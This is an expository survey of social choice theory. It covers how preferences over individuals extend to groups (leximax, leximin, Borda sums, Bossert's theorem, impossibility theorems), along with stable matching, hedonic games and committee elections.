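Minmax and maxmin compare groups only by their best and worst members. Under minmax, the chooser compares the worst members first and turns to the best only if the worst are the same. Under maxmin, the chooser compares the best members first and uses the worst to break ties. (These names follow the survey by Barberà and colleagues; Chang swaps them.) Both rules satisfy the strict form for pairs, because a pair has no other members. For larger groups they satisfy only the weak form. For example, {a, b, d} ties with {a, c, d} although b is better than c.

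### Rules based on every member

Under leximax, the chooser compares the best members of two groups, then the second best, and so on until there is a difference. Leximin works the same way from the worst member upwards. Both satisfy the strict form because, when a better outsider replaces a member, the first difference always favours the new group. The rule that compares panels of judges by their middle member first satisfies it for the same reason.

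The Borda sum, which Ravier and colleagues credit to Darmann and Klamler, ranks groups by the sum of their members' scores. With n individuals, the top one scores n − 1, the next n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. This is an additive utility with equal gaps between consecutive individuals, so it satisfies the strict form of responsiveness.

The table shows how each rule fares when a > b > c > d. The last two columns give the group that each rule ranks higher.

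| Rule | Strict form | Weak form | {a, d} or {b, c} | {a} or {a, b} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best only | No | Yes | {a, d} | Tie |
| Worst only | No | Yes | {b, c} | {a} |
| Minmax | Only up to pairs | Yes | {b, c} | {a} |
| Maxmin | Only up to pairs | Yes | {a, d} | {a} |
| Leximax | Yes | Yes | {a, d} | Authors differ |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | {b, c} | {a} |
| Borda sum | Yes | Yes | Tie | {a, b} |

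Definitions of leximax vary in how they rank two groups when one runs out of members before any difference appears. Barberà and colleagues rank the smaller group higher, so {a} is better than {a, b}. A version that Chang attributes to Maly ranks the larger group higher.

Order separability allows either convention, since it applies only to groups of the same size. But if all the members join and all are welcome, only the version that ranks the larger group higher makes sense. For four people, that version gives the same preference as the additive utilities 8, 4, 2 and 1, where each person is worth more than everyone below them combined. The other version violates membership separability, because adding b makes {a} worse but makes {c} better.

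The Borda sum has a smaller problem with group size. As Ravier and colleagues point out, the last-ranked person, d, scores 0, so adding d never changes a group's value. If everyone gets one extra point, adding d raises the group's value, but, like any such shift in utilities, this also changes some comparisons between groups of different sizes.

### How much depends on the rule?

Aziz, Lang and Monnot give an example with committees of two, in which one voter ranks a > b > c > d and another ranks d > c > b > a. If both voters use leximax, both prefer {a, d} to {b, c}, because {a, d} contains each voter's favourite. If both use leximin, both prefer {b, c}, because it leaves out each voter's least favourite. So an analyst who has only the two rankings can report a unanimous preference for either committee, depending on which rule they assume. The responsive set extension does not determine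 which committee either voter prefers.

### Weights for positions

Several of these rules belong to one family. Lee (2017), in *How long is a piece of string?*, a study of elections with several winners, lets a voter sort a committee from best to worst and give each position a weight. If the members in order are w₁, w₂, …, wₖ, the voter's utility from the committee is

λ₁u(w₁) + λ₂u(w₂) + … + λₖu(wₖ),

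where no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. Putting all the weight on the first position gives the best-only rule, putting it all on the last gives the worst-only rule, and equal weights give additive utilities.

Lee proves that every rule in this family satisfies the weak form. When a better candidate replaces a member, the utility in each position is at least as high as before, and no weight is negative, so the group's score can't fall. If every weight is positive, the strict form holds too, because the utility in at least one position has risen. If a position has zero weight, an improvement in that position alone leaves the two groups tied.

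Positive weights do not guarantee an additive preference. If the seven judges in the earlier counterexample have utilities from 7 down to 1, the weights 1, 3 and 1 produce the two panel comparisons that no additive utility can produce together.

### Bossert's theorem

Bossert (1995), in *Preference extension rules for ranking sets of alternatives with a fixed cardinality*, characterizes the complete preferences over groups of size q that satisfy responsiveness and neutrality. Responsiveness here means order separability for groups of that size. Neutrality requires that a comparison of A with B depend only on how the members of A rank against the members of B.

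Suppose the individuals have a strict ranking and there are at least 2q + 1 of them. Then a complete and transitive preference over groups of size q satisfies responsiveness and neutrality exactly when it is a lexicographic rank-ordered rule. Such a rule compares two groups position by position, in a fixed order of priority, and prefers the group with the better member at the first position where they differ. Leximax goes from the best member to the worst and leximin from the worst to the best, but a rule could also start with the third-best member. There are q! possible orders, so there are 2 rules for pairs and 720 for groups of six.

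For pairs from five people, the proof is short. Responsiveness and transitivity settle every comparison except those in which one pair contains the best and the worst of four people and the other contains the middle two. All of these have the same pattern, so neutrality leaves three possibilities:

- The outer pair always wins. This is leximax.
- The inner pair always wins. This is leximin.
- The two pairs always tie. Then {a, d} ties with {b, c}, and so does {a, e}, where e ranks below d. By transitivity {a, d} ties with {a, e}, but responsiveness makes {a, d} strictly better.

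So only leximax and leximin remain. The last step needs a fifth person. With four people, the Borda sum satisfies both conditions despite the tie. More generally, Barberà and colleagues report that the theorem fails when the number of individuals is more than q + 1 but less than 2q + 1. With exactly q + 1 individuals, any two groups differ in at most one member, so responsiveness determines the whole ranking and all the lexicographic rules agree.

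### Why does neutrality exclude so much?

Additive utilities are responsive, yet most of them are missing from Bossert's list. The reason is that they usually violate neutrality. Suppose a, b, c, d and e have utilities of 10, 5, 4, 3 and 0:

| Outer pair | Total | Inner pair | Total | Better pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, d} | 13 | {b, c} | 9 | {a, d} |
| {b, e} | 5 | {c, d} | 7 | {c, d} |

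Each row compares the best and worst of four people with the middle two, so under neutrality the outer pair must win in both rows or in neither. But the chooser has good reason to treat the rows differently. In the top row, a is far ahead of b, while c is only just ahead of d. In the bottom row, b is only just ahead of c, while e is far behind d. A neutral rule cannot take the sizes of these gaps into account.

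The Borda sum also violates neutrality, although it uses only the ranking. With five people ranked from a to e, it scores them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so {a, d} ties with {b, c} at 5 points, while {a, e} has only 4 and ranks below {b, c}. Neutrality requires the same result in both comparisons, because each time the first group contains the best and worst of the four people and the second contains the middle two. Bossert describes neutrality as ensuring that names are irrelevant, but it also makes everyone outside the two groups irrelevant. The Borda sum ignores names in the ordinary sense, but it violates neutrality because it measures the distance between two people by counting the people ranked between them.

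If a chooser must also have additive utilities, only leximax and leximin are left, whatever the size of the group. Suppose w > x > y > z are neighbours in the ranking, and add the same q − 2 other people to {w, z} and to {x, y}. If r of these others rank above the four and the rest below, the two groups differ only in positions r + 1 and r + 2. The group with w and z has the better person in position r + 1 and the worse one in position r + 2, so a lexicographic rule ranks it higher exactly when position r + 1 has priority over position r + 2.

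With additive utilities, the others' utilities cancel, so the answer must be the same for every r. Positions must therefore take priority in order from best to worst (leximax) or from worst to best (leximin). Suitable utilities exist for both rules. For groups of a fixed size in the running example, utilities of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give leximax, and 8, 7, 5 and 1 give leximin.

Both rules are extreme. When a residency program ranks 79 applicants and takes six, leximax places the intake 1, 75, 76, 77, 78, 79 above the intake 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. Leximin places the intake 73, 74, 75, 76, 77, 78 above 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 79. Few program directors would accept either comparison. Neutrality is therefore hard to defend as a description of what choosers want, though it may suit a procedure that must not depend on assumptions about how far apart the ranked individuals are.

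Another way to avoid these results is to give up completeness. The responsive set extension satisfies both responsiveness and neutrality, because it compares two groups position by position, using only how their members rank against each other. It does not rank {a, d} against {b, c}.

### Extensions for random draws

Voting theorists use other extensions for sets of tied candidates from which only one will take office. The three best known all leave some sets uncompared:

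| Extension | A is better than B if | Pairs settled | Order separability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly | every member of A ranks at least as high as every member of B | 5 of 15 | Fails |
| Fishburn | people only in A rank above all of B, and people only in B rank below all of A | 5 of 15 | Fails |
| Gärdenfors | people only in A rank above people only in B, provided neither set contains the other | 13 of 15 | Holds in the strict form |

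When one set contains the other, the Gärdenfors extension ranks the larger set higher if all the extra people are better than everyone in the smaller set, and lower if they are all worse. Maly notes that it makes every comparison the Fishburn extension makes. The Fishburn extension in turn makes every comparison Kelly's makes, and others that Kelly's does not, such as ranking {a, b, c} above {b, c, d}.

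The Fishburn extension, like Kelly's, fails even the weak form of order separability, because it leaves {a, c} and {b, c} uncompared. The Gärdenfors extension satisfies the strict form, since it ignores shared members whenever neither set contains the other. But it isn't transitive, because it ranks {a, c} above {b, c} and {b, c} above {b, d} but leaves {a, c} and {b, d} uncompared. The transitive closure of its comparisons between groups of the same size is exactly the responsive set extension.

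### Two impossibility theorems

*A note on the extension of an order on a set* (Kannai and Peleg, 1984) shows that two mild conditions rule out a complete preference over sets that suits random draws. The first, the Gärdenfors principle, is that adding a new best member improves a set and adding a new worst member makes it worse. The second, usually called independence, is that if A is strictly better than B, adding the same outsider to both never makes B strictly better. With six or more individuals, no complete and transitive preference over all non-empty sets satisfies both conditions.

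The proof begins by showing that every set ties with the pair of its best and worst members. Let a set have members x₁ > x₂ > … > xₖ. By the Gärdenfors principle, {x₁} is better than {x₁, …, xₖ₋₁}, because each added member is worse than everyone already in the set. Adding xₖ to both sides makes {x₁, xₖ} at least as good as the whole set. Similarly, {x₂, …, xₖ} is better than {xₖ}, and adding x₁ to both makes the whole set at least as good as {x₁, xₖ}.

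Now take six people, a > b > c > d > e > f, and compare {c} with {b, e}.

- Suppose {c} is better. Adding f makes {c, f} at least as good as {b, e, f}. Since only the extremes matter, {c, d, e, f} is then at least as good as {b, c, d, e, f}. But adding b, who is better than all the others, should have improved the set.
- Suppose {b, e} is at least as good. Then it is better than {d}, since {c} is better than {d}. Adding a makes {a, b, e} at least as good as {a, d}, so {a, b, c, d, e} is at least as good as {a, b, c, d}. But adding e, who is worse than all the others, should have made the set worse.

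A complete preference has to satisfy one of these suppositions, and both lead to a contradiction.

Barberà and Pattanaik proved a related theorem in the same year using strict independence, which requires that a set strictly better than another remain strictly better when the same outsider is added to both. With just three individuals, this condition contradicts the Gärdenfors principle, even if the preference is neither complete nor transitive. If a > b > c, the principle makes {a} better than {a, b}, so adding c makes {a, c} better than {a, b, c}. The principle also makes {b, c} better than {c}, so adding a makes {a, b, c} better than {a, c}, which contradicts the first ranking.

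### Which condition to drop when everyone joins

When all the members join, the Gärdenfors principle is the condition to drop, because its rationale assumes that one member is drawn at random. Dropping it removes the contradictions, since additive utilities satisfy strict independence for any number of people. Kannai and Peleg report Peter Fishburn's observation that the Gärdenfors principle rules out ranking groups by the sum of their members' utilities, while independence rules out ranking them by the average.

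Ranking groups by average utility violates independence. With utilities of 10, 8, 4 and 1 for a, b, c and d, {b, d} has a higher average than {c}, 4.5 against 4. After a joins both groups, {a, c} has the higher average, 7 against about 6.3. Maxmin also ranks {b, d} above {c}, because b is better than c. Once a is in both groups, their best members tie, and {a, c} ranks higher because its worst member is better. Barberà and colleagues mistakenly list maxmin among the rules that satisfy independence; Maly credits Arlegi with finding the error in 2003.

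The conflict comes from independence, which also applies to groups of different sizes, such as {c} and {b, e} in the proof. Order separability does not cause it, because averages satisfy both order separability and the Gärdenfors principle.

The Gärdenfors principle may still be reasonable for some committees. Maly suggests one in which nobody knows in advance how much influence each member will have. If one member may end up making all the decisions, a voter faces something close to a random draw, even though every member serves.

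Dropping the Gärdenfors principle doesn't remove every impossibility either. Endriss describes a computer search through 20 conditions on preferences over sets, which found 84 minimal combinations that are impossible for some number of individuals up to eight. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, highlight one that doesn't use the principle. For five or more individuals, no complete and transitive preference can satisfy strict independence, rank the union of two sets at least as high as the worse of them, and always rank the middle one of three people above the pair of the other two. The last requirement expresses caution about which member of a set will be drawn. When every member joins, a chooser has no general reason to accept this requirement, because the pair includes someone better than the middle person and may be worth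 more.

### Keeping both conditions

The Gärdenfors principle and independence can both be kept by giving up completeness. Kannai and Peleg note that both hold if A is at least as good as B only when A's best member is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. This rule satisfies the weak form of order separability and leaves {a, d} and {b, c} uncompared. According to Barberà and colleagues, when there are four or more people, it is the only reflexive and transitive preference over sets that satisfies the Gärdenfors principle, independence and neutrality.

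The alternative is to rank fewer sets. Both theorems assume the chooser must rank every non-empty set, but in practice many groups are impossible. For example, if every committee must have exactly q members, neither condition ever applies, because adding a person to a permitted committee makes it too large.

Maly studies which families of sets escape the theorems in this way. Sometimes removing a single set is enough. With six people, leaving out {e, f}, the pair of the two lowest-ranked, makes the Gärdenfors principle and independence compatible. Leaving out a set that contains both a and f doesn't help, because Kannai and Peleg's proof never uses such a set. With three people, leaving out {a} allows even strict independence:

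{a, b} ≻ {b} ≻ {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c} ≻ {b, c} ≻ {c}.

This works because the contradiction started from the comparison between {a} and {a, b}.

In an election, the organiser has to choose the rule before seeing any ballots, so the permitted sets must be ones to which the theorems don't apply, whatever ranking a voter submits. Maly proves that checking this is very hard in general. For complete preferences, the problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. With strict independence, it is still coNP-complete even if the preference over sets may be incomplete. These results assume an explicit list of the permitted sets. If the organiser describes them by a compact list of conditions instead, the difficulty can grow exponentially.

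Knowing the ranking in advance helps only partly. Maly and Woltran show in *Ranking Specific Sets of Objects* that, for a given ranking and family of sets, it is NP-complete to decide whether a complete preference can satisfy both conditions. If the preference may be incomplete, at least one always satisfies the Gärdenfors principle and independence, and a fast test can determine whether one can satisfy strict independence as well.

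## What does order separability secure in matching, coalition formation and committee elections?

When colleges choose whole classes, order separability up to a quota guarantees that a stable matching exists, and a clearinghouse can find one from rankings of individual students. Coalition formation has no similar guarantee, since every division of people into groups can be unstable even when preferences are additive. In committee elections, order separability implies that every voter must like some committees less than another committee. But the best-known theorem about voting rules under which voters never gain by lying relies on membership separability instead.

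### Stable matchings from rankings of individuals

Suppose students apply to colleges, each with a fixed number of places. A student and a college form a blocking pair if the student prefers that college to their current assignment, and the college either has a vacancy it would like to give them or has admitted someone it ranks lower. An outcome is stable if it has no blocking pairs and no unwanted matches.

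This definition uses only rankings of individuals, although a college cares about its whole class. Order separability justifies this simplification. If a college holds {c, d} and b wants to come, replacing d with b improves the class because b ranks above d. A college that valued c and d as a team might reject b, in which case the college and b would not block the matching.

Order separability also means that checking pairs is enough to establish stability. Suppose a college and several students could all gain by regrouping, so that the college moves from class A to a better class B. Counting vacancies as members, some newcomer must rank above someone who left, because otherwise A would dominate B and the college could not prefer B. Either that newcomer is a student, who already formed a blocking pair with the college, or it is a vacancy, in which case the college had a student it would rather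 replace with an empty place.

Roth concludes that the set of stable outcomes depends only on the rankings of individuals. A clearinghouse therefore doesn't need to know whether a college prefers {a, d} to {b, c}.

The standard way to find a stable outcome is the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each student applies to their favourite college. Each college tentatively holds its highest-ranked acceptable applicants, up to its quota, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and the colleges choose again from the new applicants and those they already hold. The process ends when no rejected student has an acceptable college left to try.

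The outcome is stable by an argument that *Note Two Sided Matching Theory* (2025) gives for one-to-one matching. If a student prefers some college to their final place, they must have applied there earlier and been rejected. The college rejected them either because they were unacceptable or because it was full of students it ranked higher. Since then it has only replaced students with others it ranks higher, so it has no reason to admit the rejected student now.

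Roth also describes a version of the algorithm that produces the best stable outcome for every college. Each college gets its favourites among all the students it receives in any stable outcome, up to its quota. If one stable outcome gave a college {a, d} and another gave it {b, c}, this outcome would give it {a, b}. So the college can identify its best stable class without deciding between {a, d} and {b, c}, a comparison that its ranking of individual students leaves open.

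In later work on market design, Roth reports that clearinghouses built around deferred acceptance have sometimes helped to reorganise markets that had failed.

### Colleges can still gain by misreporting

If every college has just one place, the version of deferred acceptance that favours colleges gives them no reason to lie about their rankings. Roth proved that when colleges have several places, no procedure that always produces a stable outcome makes honest reporting the best choice for every college, even if their preferences are responsive.

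The proof uses three colleges and four students. College X has two places, and Y and Z have one each. Every college would rather admit any student than leave a place empty.

| College | Ranking of students | Student | Ranking of colleges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | a > b > c > d | a | Z > X > Y |
| Y | a > b > c > d | b | Y > X > Z |
| Z | c > a > b > d | c | X > Z > Y |
| | | d | X > Y > Z |

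With honest rankings, there is only one stable outcome. It gives every student their first choice, so X gets its two lowest-ranked students, c and d. But X can do better by leaving students off its list:

| What X reports | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its true ranking | c, d | b | a |
| Everyone except c | a, d | b | c |
| Only b and d | b, d | a | c |

Each row shows the only outcome that is stable for the reported rankings, so X gains under any stable procedure the clearinghouse uses. If X rejects c, its third choice, then c applies to Z, which drops a to make room. X is next on a's list, so X obtains a, its first choice.

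Roth's proof uses the last row of the table, although X gains even more by leaving out only c. All three colleges prefer the outcome in the last row to the honest outcome, which also illustrates another result in the paper. When each college has one place, no outcome can be better for every college than the stable outcome they like best.

Order separability is enough to show that X gains. The college doesn't need to compare {a, d} with {b, c}, because both {a, d} and {b, d} are better than {c, d} whatever X's utilities are. The condition makes stable outcomes easy to find, but it also makes it clear when someone has gained by lying.

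Splitting X into two colleges with one place each does not solve the problem, because the two places then count as separate participants with separate interests. Gale and Marilda Sotomayor used this device to turn college admissions into one-to-one matching, and it preserves the stable outcomes. An earlier theorem of Dubins and Freedman implies that, under the procedure that favours colleges, no group of one-place colleges can lie in a way that makes every member strictly better off. In the example, one of X's places gets a instead of c, and the other keeps d. The theorem allows X as a whole to gain in this way because only one of its two places is better off.

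Each student takes only one place, so honesty is always a best strategy for students in the version where they apply to colleges. To manipulate the outcome, X has to predict that c will displace a at Z and that a will then choose X, and a real college may lack the information to do this.

### When workers care about their colleagues

So far, only colleges have cared about groups, but a worker may also care about who else works at a firm. Dutta and Massó (1997), in *Stability of Matchings When Individuals Have Preferences Over Colleagues*, study stability in that case. A matching is in the core if no group of firms and workers could all do better by matching among themselves instead. Dutta and Massó assume that firms' preferences are substitutable, which roughly means that a firm never loses interest in one worker because another has become unavailable.

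The core is never empty if workers care about the firm first and about colleagues only when comparing jobs at the same firm. A matching that is stable when colleagues are ignored is then in the core. A worker would join a deviation only if it took them to a better firm or kept them at the same one, so the same firm and workers could upset the matching even if colleagues were ignored, which contradicts its stability.

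A matching in the core also exists when some workers are couples who would rather work together at any firm than apart, and don't care who else works there, if firms meet a stronger form of substitutability. Dutta and Massó find such a matching by running deferred acceptance with each couple as a single applicant, splitting up any couple that gets no joint offer, and repeating until no more couples need splitting.

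Stability can fail if workers put colleagues before the firm. It can fail even when all workers agree on one ranking of their colleagues and their preferences over groups satisfy order separability. A simplified version of Dutta and Massó's example has four workers, ranked a > b > c > d by everyone, and two firms:

- The small firm has two places. It ranks a > b > d and refuses any group that includes c.
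- The large firm has three places. It wants b, c and d and refuses any group that includes a.

Every worker prefers having a job to being unemployed, and likes having more colleagues. Worker b values a at 10, c at 8 and d at 5, so b would rather work with c and d than with only a. Worker d values a at 10, b at 5 and c at 3, so d would rather work with only a than with b and c.

In any stable matching, a must work at the small firm. Otherwise a would be unemployed, and the small firm could improve its staff by filling a vacancy with a or replacing d with a. Any worker it kept would welcome the change. That leaves three possibilities:

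| Small firm | Large firm | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, b | c, d | b joins c and d at the large firm |
| a | b, c, d | d joins a at the small firm |
| a, d | b, c | b takes d's place at the small firm |

Everyone involved in each change gains, including the hiring firm. After the last change, d can return to the large firm, and the cycle starts again. Leaving b, c or d unemployed doesn't help, because the same offers are then at least as attractive to them.

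All the preferences over colleagues in this example can be additive. The shared ranking doesn't determine how one excellent colleague compares with two weaker ones, and the instability arises because b and d settle such comparisons in opposite ways. Dutta and Massó also give an example with five workers in which the core is empty even though every worker's preferences satisfy membership separability.

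These examples show only that the core can be empty. *A solution to matching with preferences over colleagues* (2007) presents a method that finds every matching in the core, if there are any, without restricting anyone's preferences. The method can also find partial solutions that may be useful when the core is empty.

### Additive preferences without a stable partition

In hedonic games, people divide themselves into groups, with no firms or colleges involved. If preferences are additive, a group's value to a person is the sum of the values they assign to its other members, and being alone is worth zero.

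Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, and separately Bogomolnaia and Jackson, proved that some additive games have no stable partition, even though additivity implies order separability, membership separability and strong independence. Barberà and colleagues point out that these results are more striking because they hold under such a strong assumption.

In one example, five people sit in a circle, and each values the person on their left at 2, the person on their right at 1, and each of the other two at −4.

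In any group of three or more, at least two members are not neighbours. Each of them gets at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 from the group and would rather be alone. A stable partition can therefore contain only pairs of neighbours and people on their own. Since five is odd, at least one person, say p, must be alone.

The neighbour q, who has p on their left, is either alone or paired with the neighbour on their right, so q currently gets at most 1. Joining p would give q a value of 2 and p a value of 1, which is better for p than being alone. So p and q will form a pair, whichever partition they start from.

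This rules out several kinds of stability. The core is empty because p and q can always gain together. No partition is Nash stable, because q wants to move, and none is individually stable, because p welcomes the move. Some partitions would be stable if people needed their old group's permission to leave. For example, with two pairs and one person alone, q's old partner would refuse because they would lose a companion worth 2.

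The example depends on neighbours valuing each other differently. Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that a Nash stable partition always exists if every two people place the same value on each other. Any partition that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities is then Nash stable. If someone could gain 3 by moving to another group, the other members of the old and new groups would together gain 3 as well, so the total would rise by 6 and could not have been at its maximum.

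Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) prove in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that it is hard to find a partition whose total utility is even close to the maximum. For games with n people, no fast method can guarantee a total within a factor of n^0.99 of the maximum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is true even if two people always value each other equally and only three different values occur. But if all the values in the game add up to zero or more, a fast randomised method comes within a factor that grows only as the logarithm of n.

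### Size limits and majority votes

In practice, groups often have size limits. In *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who divides students into project groups and wants to avoid requests to switch. They find that a minimum group size can prevent even a very weak form of stability, in which a person may move only if nobody in the old or new group objects.

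Suppose four students must form groups of two or three, so the only option is two pairs. Student a values each of the others at 1, and each of them values a at 1, but b, c and d place no value on one another. If the pairs are {a, b} and {c, d}, then c wants to join a and b. Student a is pleased, and neither b nor d minds. The other two ways to form pairs have the same problem, so no arrangement is stable.

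The difficulty arises because c's move leaves d alone, in a group below the minimum size. If the teacher bans such moves, all three arrangements become stable. Bullinger and colleagues prove that, with this ban, a partition satisfying the weak form of stability exists for all additive preferences, as long as the students can be divided into groups of permitted sizes. If every two students value each other equally, even a Nash stable partition exists.

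Without such guarantees, it can be hard to tell whether a stable partition exists. When groups have a maximum size of two or more but no minimum, the problem is NP-complete for both Nash stability and individual stability. But a fast method can find a partition that is stable when a move needs the consent of both the group a member leaves and the group they join.

An organiser could instead ask for a strongly popular partition, which is one that would beat every other partition in a head-to-head vote where indifferent people abstain. *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games* (Gilboa, 2026) shows that checking whether an additive game has such a partition is easy if nobody assigns anyone a negative value. Everyone is then at least as well off in a single group of all the people as in any other group, so only that partition could be strongly popular.

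We can tell when the big group wins by drawing a line between two people whenever at least one of them assigns the other a positive value. If the lines connect everyone, directly or through others, any other partition separates two people joined by a line, so someone loses and nobody gains. The big group therefore wins every vote. If the lines leave two or more separate clusters, splitting the group into those clusters changes nobody's utility, and the vote is a tie.

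The problem becomes much harder with negative values. Gilboa proves that it is then complete for PCW, a complexity class that contains all of NP. So even though additive utilities make preferences easy to write down, finding a division that people will accept can still be hard.

### Voting on members one at a time

In an election where any number of candidates can win, voters can name the candidates they want, and the organiser can decide on each one separately. For example, a club might admit everyone whom a majority of its members want.

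A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better result by lying. In 1991 Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou identified all the strategy-proof rules for elections of this kind. They assumed that every set of candidates wins under some ballots, and that voters have strict preferences that satisfy membership separability. A rule is then strategy-proof exactly when it works as follows:

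- For each candidate, the rule specifies which groups of supporters are enough to elect that candidate.
- Adding supporters to a group that is already large enough never makes it insufficient.
- A candidate wins exactly when the voters who welcome them form one of these groups.

If the rule also treats all voters alike, each candidate has a quota and wins by reaching it.

Voters have no reason to vote dishonestly under these rules. A voter's ballot on candidate *a* affects only whether *a* is elected, and a vote for *a* can never keep *a* out. If the voter wants *a* on the committee, membership separability implies that they prefer any committee with *a* to the same committee without *a*. The voter therefore doesn't need to predict who else will win. The harder part of the theorem is proving that no other rules are strategy-proof.

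Barberà and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't include a ranking of candidates. Order separability is neither necessary nor sufficient for honest voting here. In the earlier example with three musicians, the preferences satisfy membership separability but not order separability. A voter with those preferences has no reason to lie, because adding any musician always improves the group.

By contrast, a voter who wants exactly one of two candidates can satisfy order separability and still gain by lying. Suppose this voter ranks {a} ≻ {b} ≻ ∅ ≻ {a, b}, and a candidate needs two votes out of three. The second voter supports both candidates and the third supports only b. If the first voter honestly supports only a, both candidates win, which is that voter's worst result. If the first voter supports nobody, only b wins.

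Strategy-proof rules can also elect a committee when every voter prefers another. Suppose there are three candidates and three voters, each of whom values a different candidate at 3 and the other two at −1 each. Majority rule elects nobody, because each candidate has only one supporter. But all three voters would rather elect all three candidates, which is worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 to each voter.

### Pareto optimal committees

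A committee is Pareto optimal if no other permitted committee is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. In the last example, electing nobody is not Pareto optimal. From here on, every committee has k members and voters rank the individual candidates, so order separability matters again.

Comparing candidates one at a time isn't enough to identify Pareto optimal committees. Aziz, Lang and Monnot, in *Computing Pareto Optimal Committees*, give an example with four voters and committees of two:

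| Voter | Ranking | Why {a, b} is better than {c, d} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a > c > b > d | a is above c, and b is above d |
| 2 | a > d > b > c | a is above d, and b is above c |
| 3 | b > c > a > d | b is above c, and a is above d |
| 4 | b > d > a > c | b is above d, and a is above c |

Order separability and transitivity imply that every voter prefers {a, b} to {c, d}. Comparing candidates individually doesn't seem to rule out c or d, because no candidate ranks above another on every ballot.

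Finding a committee that avoids this problem is easy. The organiser gives each candidate points for their position on each ballot, with more points for higher positions (as in Borda scoring), and elects the k candidates with the most points. If another committee of k candidates were at least as good for every voter in the responsive set extension and better for one, it would have a higher total score, which is impossible because the elected committee already has the highest total.

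Checking whether a particular committee is Pareto optimal is much harder. Aziz and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete by connecting it to vertex cover, a graph problem that amounts to deciding whether at most k guards can be placed at street crossings so that every street has a guard at one end or the other.

The candidates are the crossings and k extra people, and the k extra people form the current committee. For every street and every extra person, one voter approves of that person and the two crossings at the ends of that street. One more voter approves only of the two crossings at the ends of one particular street. Voters compare committees by the number of members they approve of.

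Each voter for a street currently has one approved committee member. Any different committee must drop at least one of the extra people. Every street has a voter who approved of the dropped person, and to keep that voter satisfied, the new committee must include a crossing at one end of the street. So an improvement is possible only if k guards can cover every street. Conversely, if k guards can cover every street, electing their crossings satisfies all these voters and is better for the last voter, who currently has no approved member. Any guards left over can go to other crossings.

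These voters are indifferent between many candidates, but Aziz and colleagues extend the result to strict rankings. The result matters to any organisation that already has a committee and wants to know whether it can improve it without making anyone worse off. The organisation can easily find some Pareto optimal committee, but that committee may be worse for some voters than the current one.

The difficulty also depends on how voters compare committees. With leximax, finding a Pareto optimal committee is again easy, and checking whether a given committee is Pareto optimal is hard. If voters care only about the worst member, both tasks are easy. If they care only about the best member and can have ties in their rankings, even finding a Pareto optimal committee is NP-hard.

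For the responsive, leximax and worst-only extensions, Aziz and colleagues also give fast methods that are Pareto optimal and strategy-proof. These methods adapt serial dictatorship, in which voters take turns narrowing the choice. But if preferences are responsive and the first voter has a strict ranking, that voter's k favourites are the only committee left after the first turn, so other voters have a say only when the first voter is indifferent.

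### Which voting rules avoid dominated committees?

Voters' rankings of candidates leave some comparisons between committees open, so it may be unclear whether a committee is Pareto optimal. In *Pareto-efficiency of ordinal multiwinner voting rules*, Lainé, Lang and colleagues (2025) take the same approach to this as the work on possible and necessary stability. A committee is possibly Pareto optimal if it is Pareto optimal for at least one way of completing the voters' preferences, and necessarily Pareto optimal if it is Pareto optimal for all of them.

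In the earlier example, two voters rank a > b > c > d and d > c > b > a, and two candidates are to be elected. The pairs {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d} are necessarily Pareto optimal, because replacing any of them with another pair would definitely make one of the voters worse off. The other two, {a, d} and {b, c}, are only possibly Pareto optimal, because both voters might prefer {a, d} to {b, c}, or both might prefer {b, c} to {a, d}.

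Lainé and colleagues compare many voting rules by these standards. The table gives some of their results for rules that may return several tied committees.

| Rule | Who wins | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectionist | The set that the most voters have as their top k | Every winning committee is necessarily Pareto optimal |
| Sequential plurality | Again and again, the candidate whom the most voters rank first among those not yet elected | Every winning committee is possibly Pareto optimal |
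| k-Borda | The k candidates with the highest Borda scores | Every winning committee is possibly Pareto optimal |
| Bloc | The k candidates who are most often in a voter's top k | At least one winning committee is possibly Pareto optimal |
| Number of external defeats | The committee whose members have the most majority wins over outsiders | None |

The perfectionist rule meets the strictest standard because its winner is always some voter's favourite committee, but that is a poor reason to use it. If two voters share the same top k candidates and no other voters agree on a favourite committee, those two voters decide the election, even if everyone else ranks those k candidates last. Lainé and colleagues conclude that the standard is too strong. They also prove that no rule that scores candidates separately and elects the k highest scorers can meet it when there are at least 2k + 1 candidates.

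Sequential plurality offers a little more than k-Borda, because it never elects a committee when every voter using leximax would prefer another. This holds because each winner is some voter's favourite among the candidates who have not yet won. The single transferable vote, which eliminates weak candidates and transfers their votes, has the same property. But with five or more candidates, k-Borda can elect {b, c} even when every voter using leximax would prefer another pair.

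Bloc can elect a committee even when every voter prefers another, because it ignores the order of candidates within a voter's top k. In one of Lainé and colleagues' examples, four voters elect a committee of two. All four rank z above y, but each has either both or neither in their top two, so y and z tie. Candidate x ties with them, so Bloc can elect {x, y} although every voter must prefer {x, z}.

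Majority comparisons can cause more serious trouble, but not when every committee member beats every outsider in a majority vote. Lainé and colleagues prove that such a committee is always possibly Pareto optimal.

The argument works by counting pairs of candidates. Suppose a rival committee dominates the winning one for every voter and differs from it in r members. Pairing each of the r members only in the winning committee with each of the r only in the rival gives r² comparisons per voter. Each voter ranks the rival's best differing member above all r on the other side, its second best above at least r − 1, and so on. Each voter therefore favours the rival's member in at least r(r + 1)/2 comparisons, which is more than half. But if every winning member beats every outsider by majority, the winning side must be favoured in more than half of the comparisons across all voters, which is a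 contradiction.

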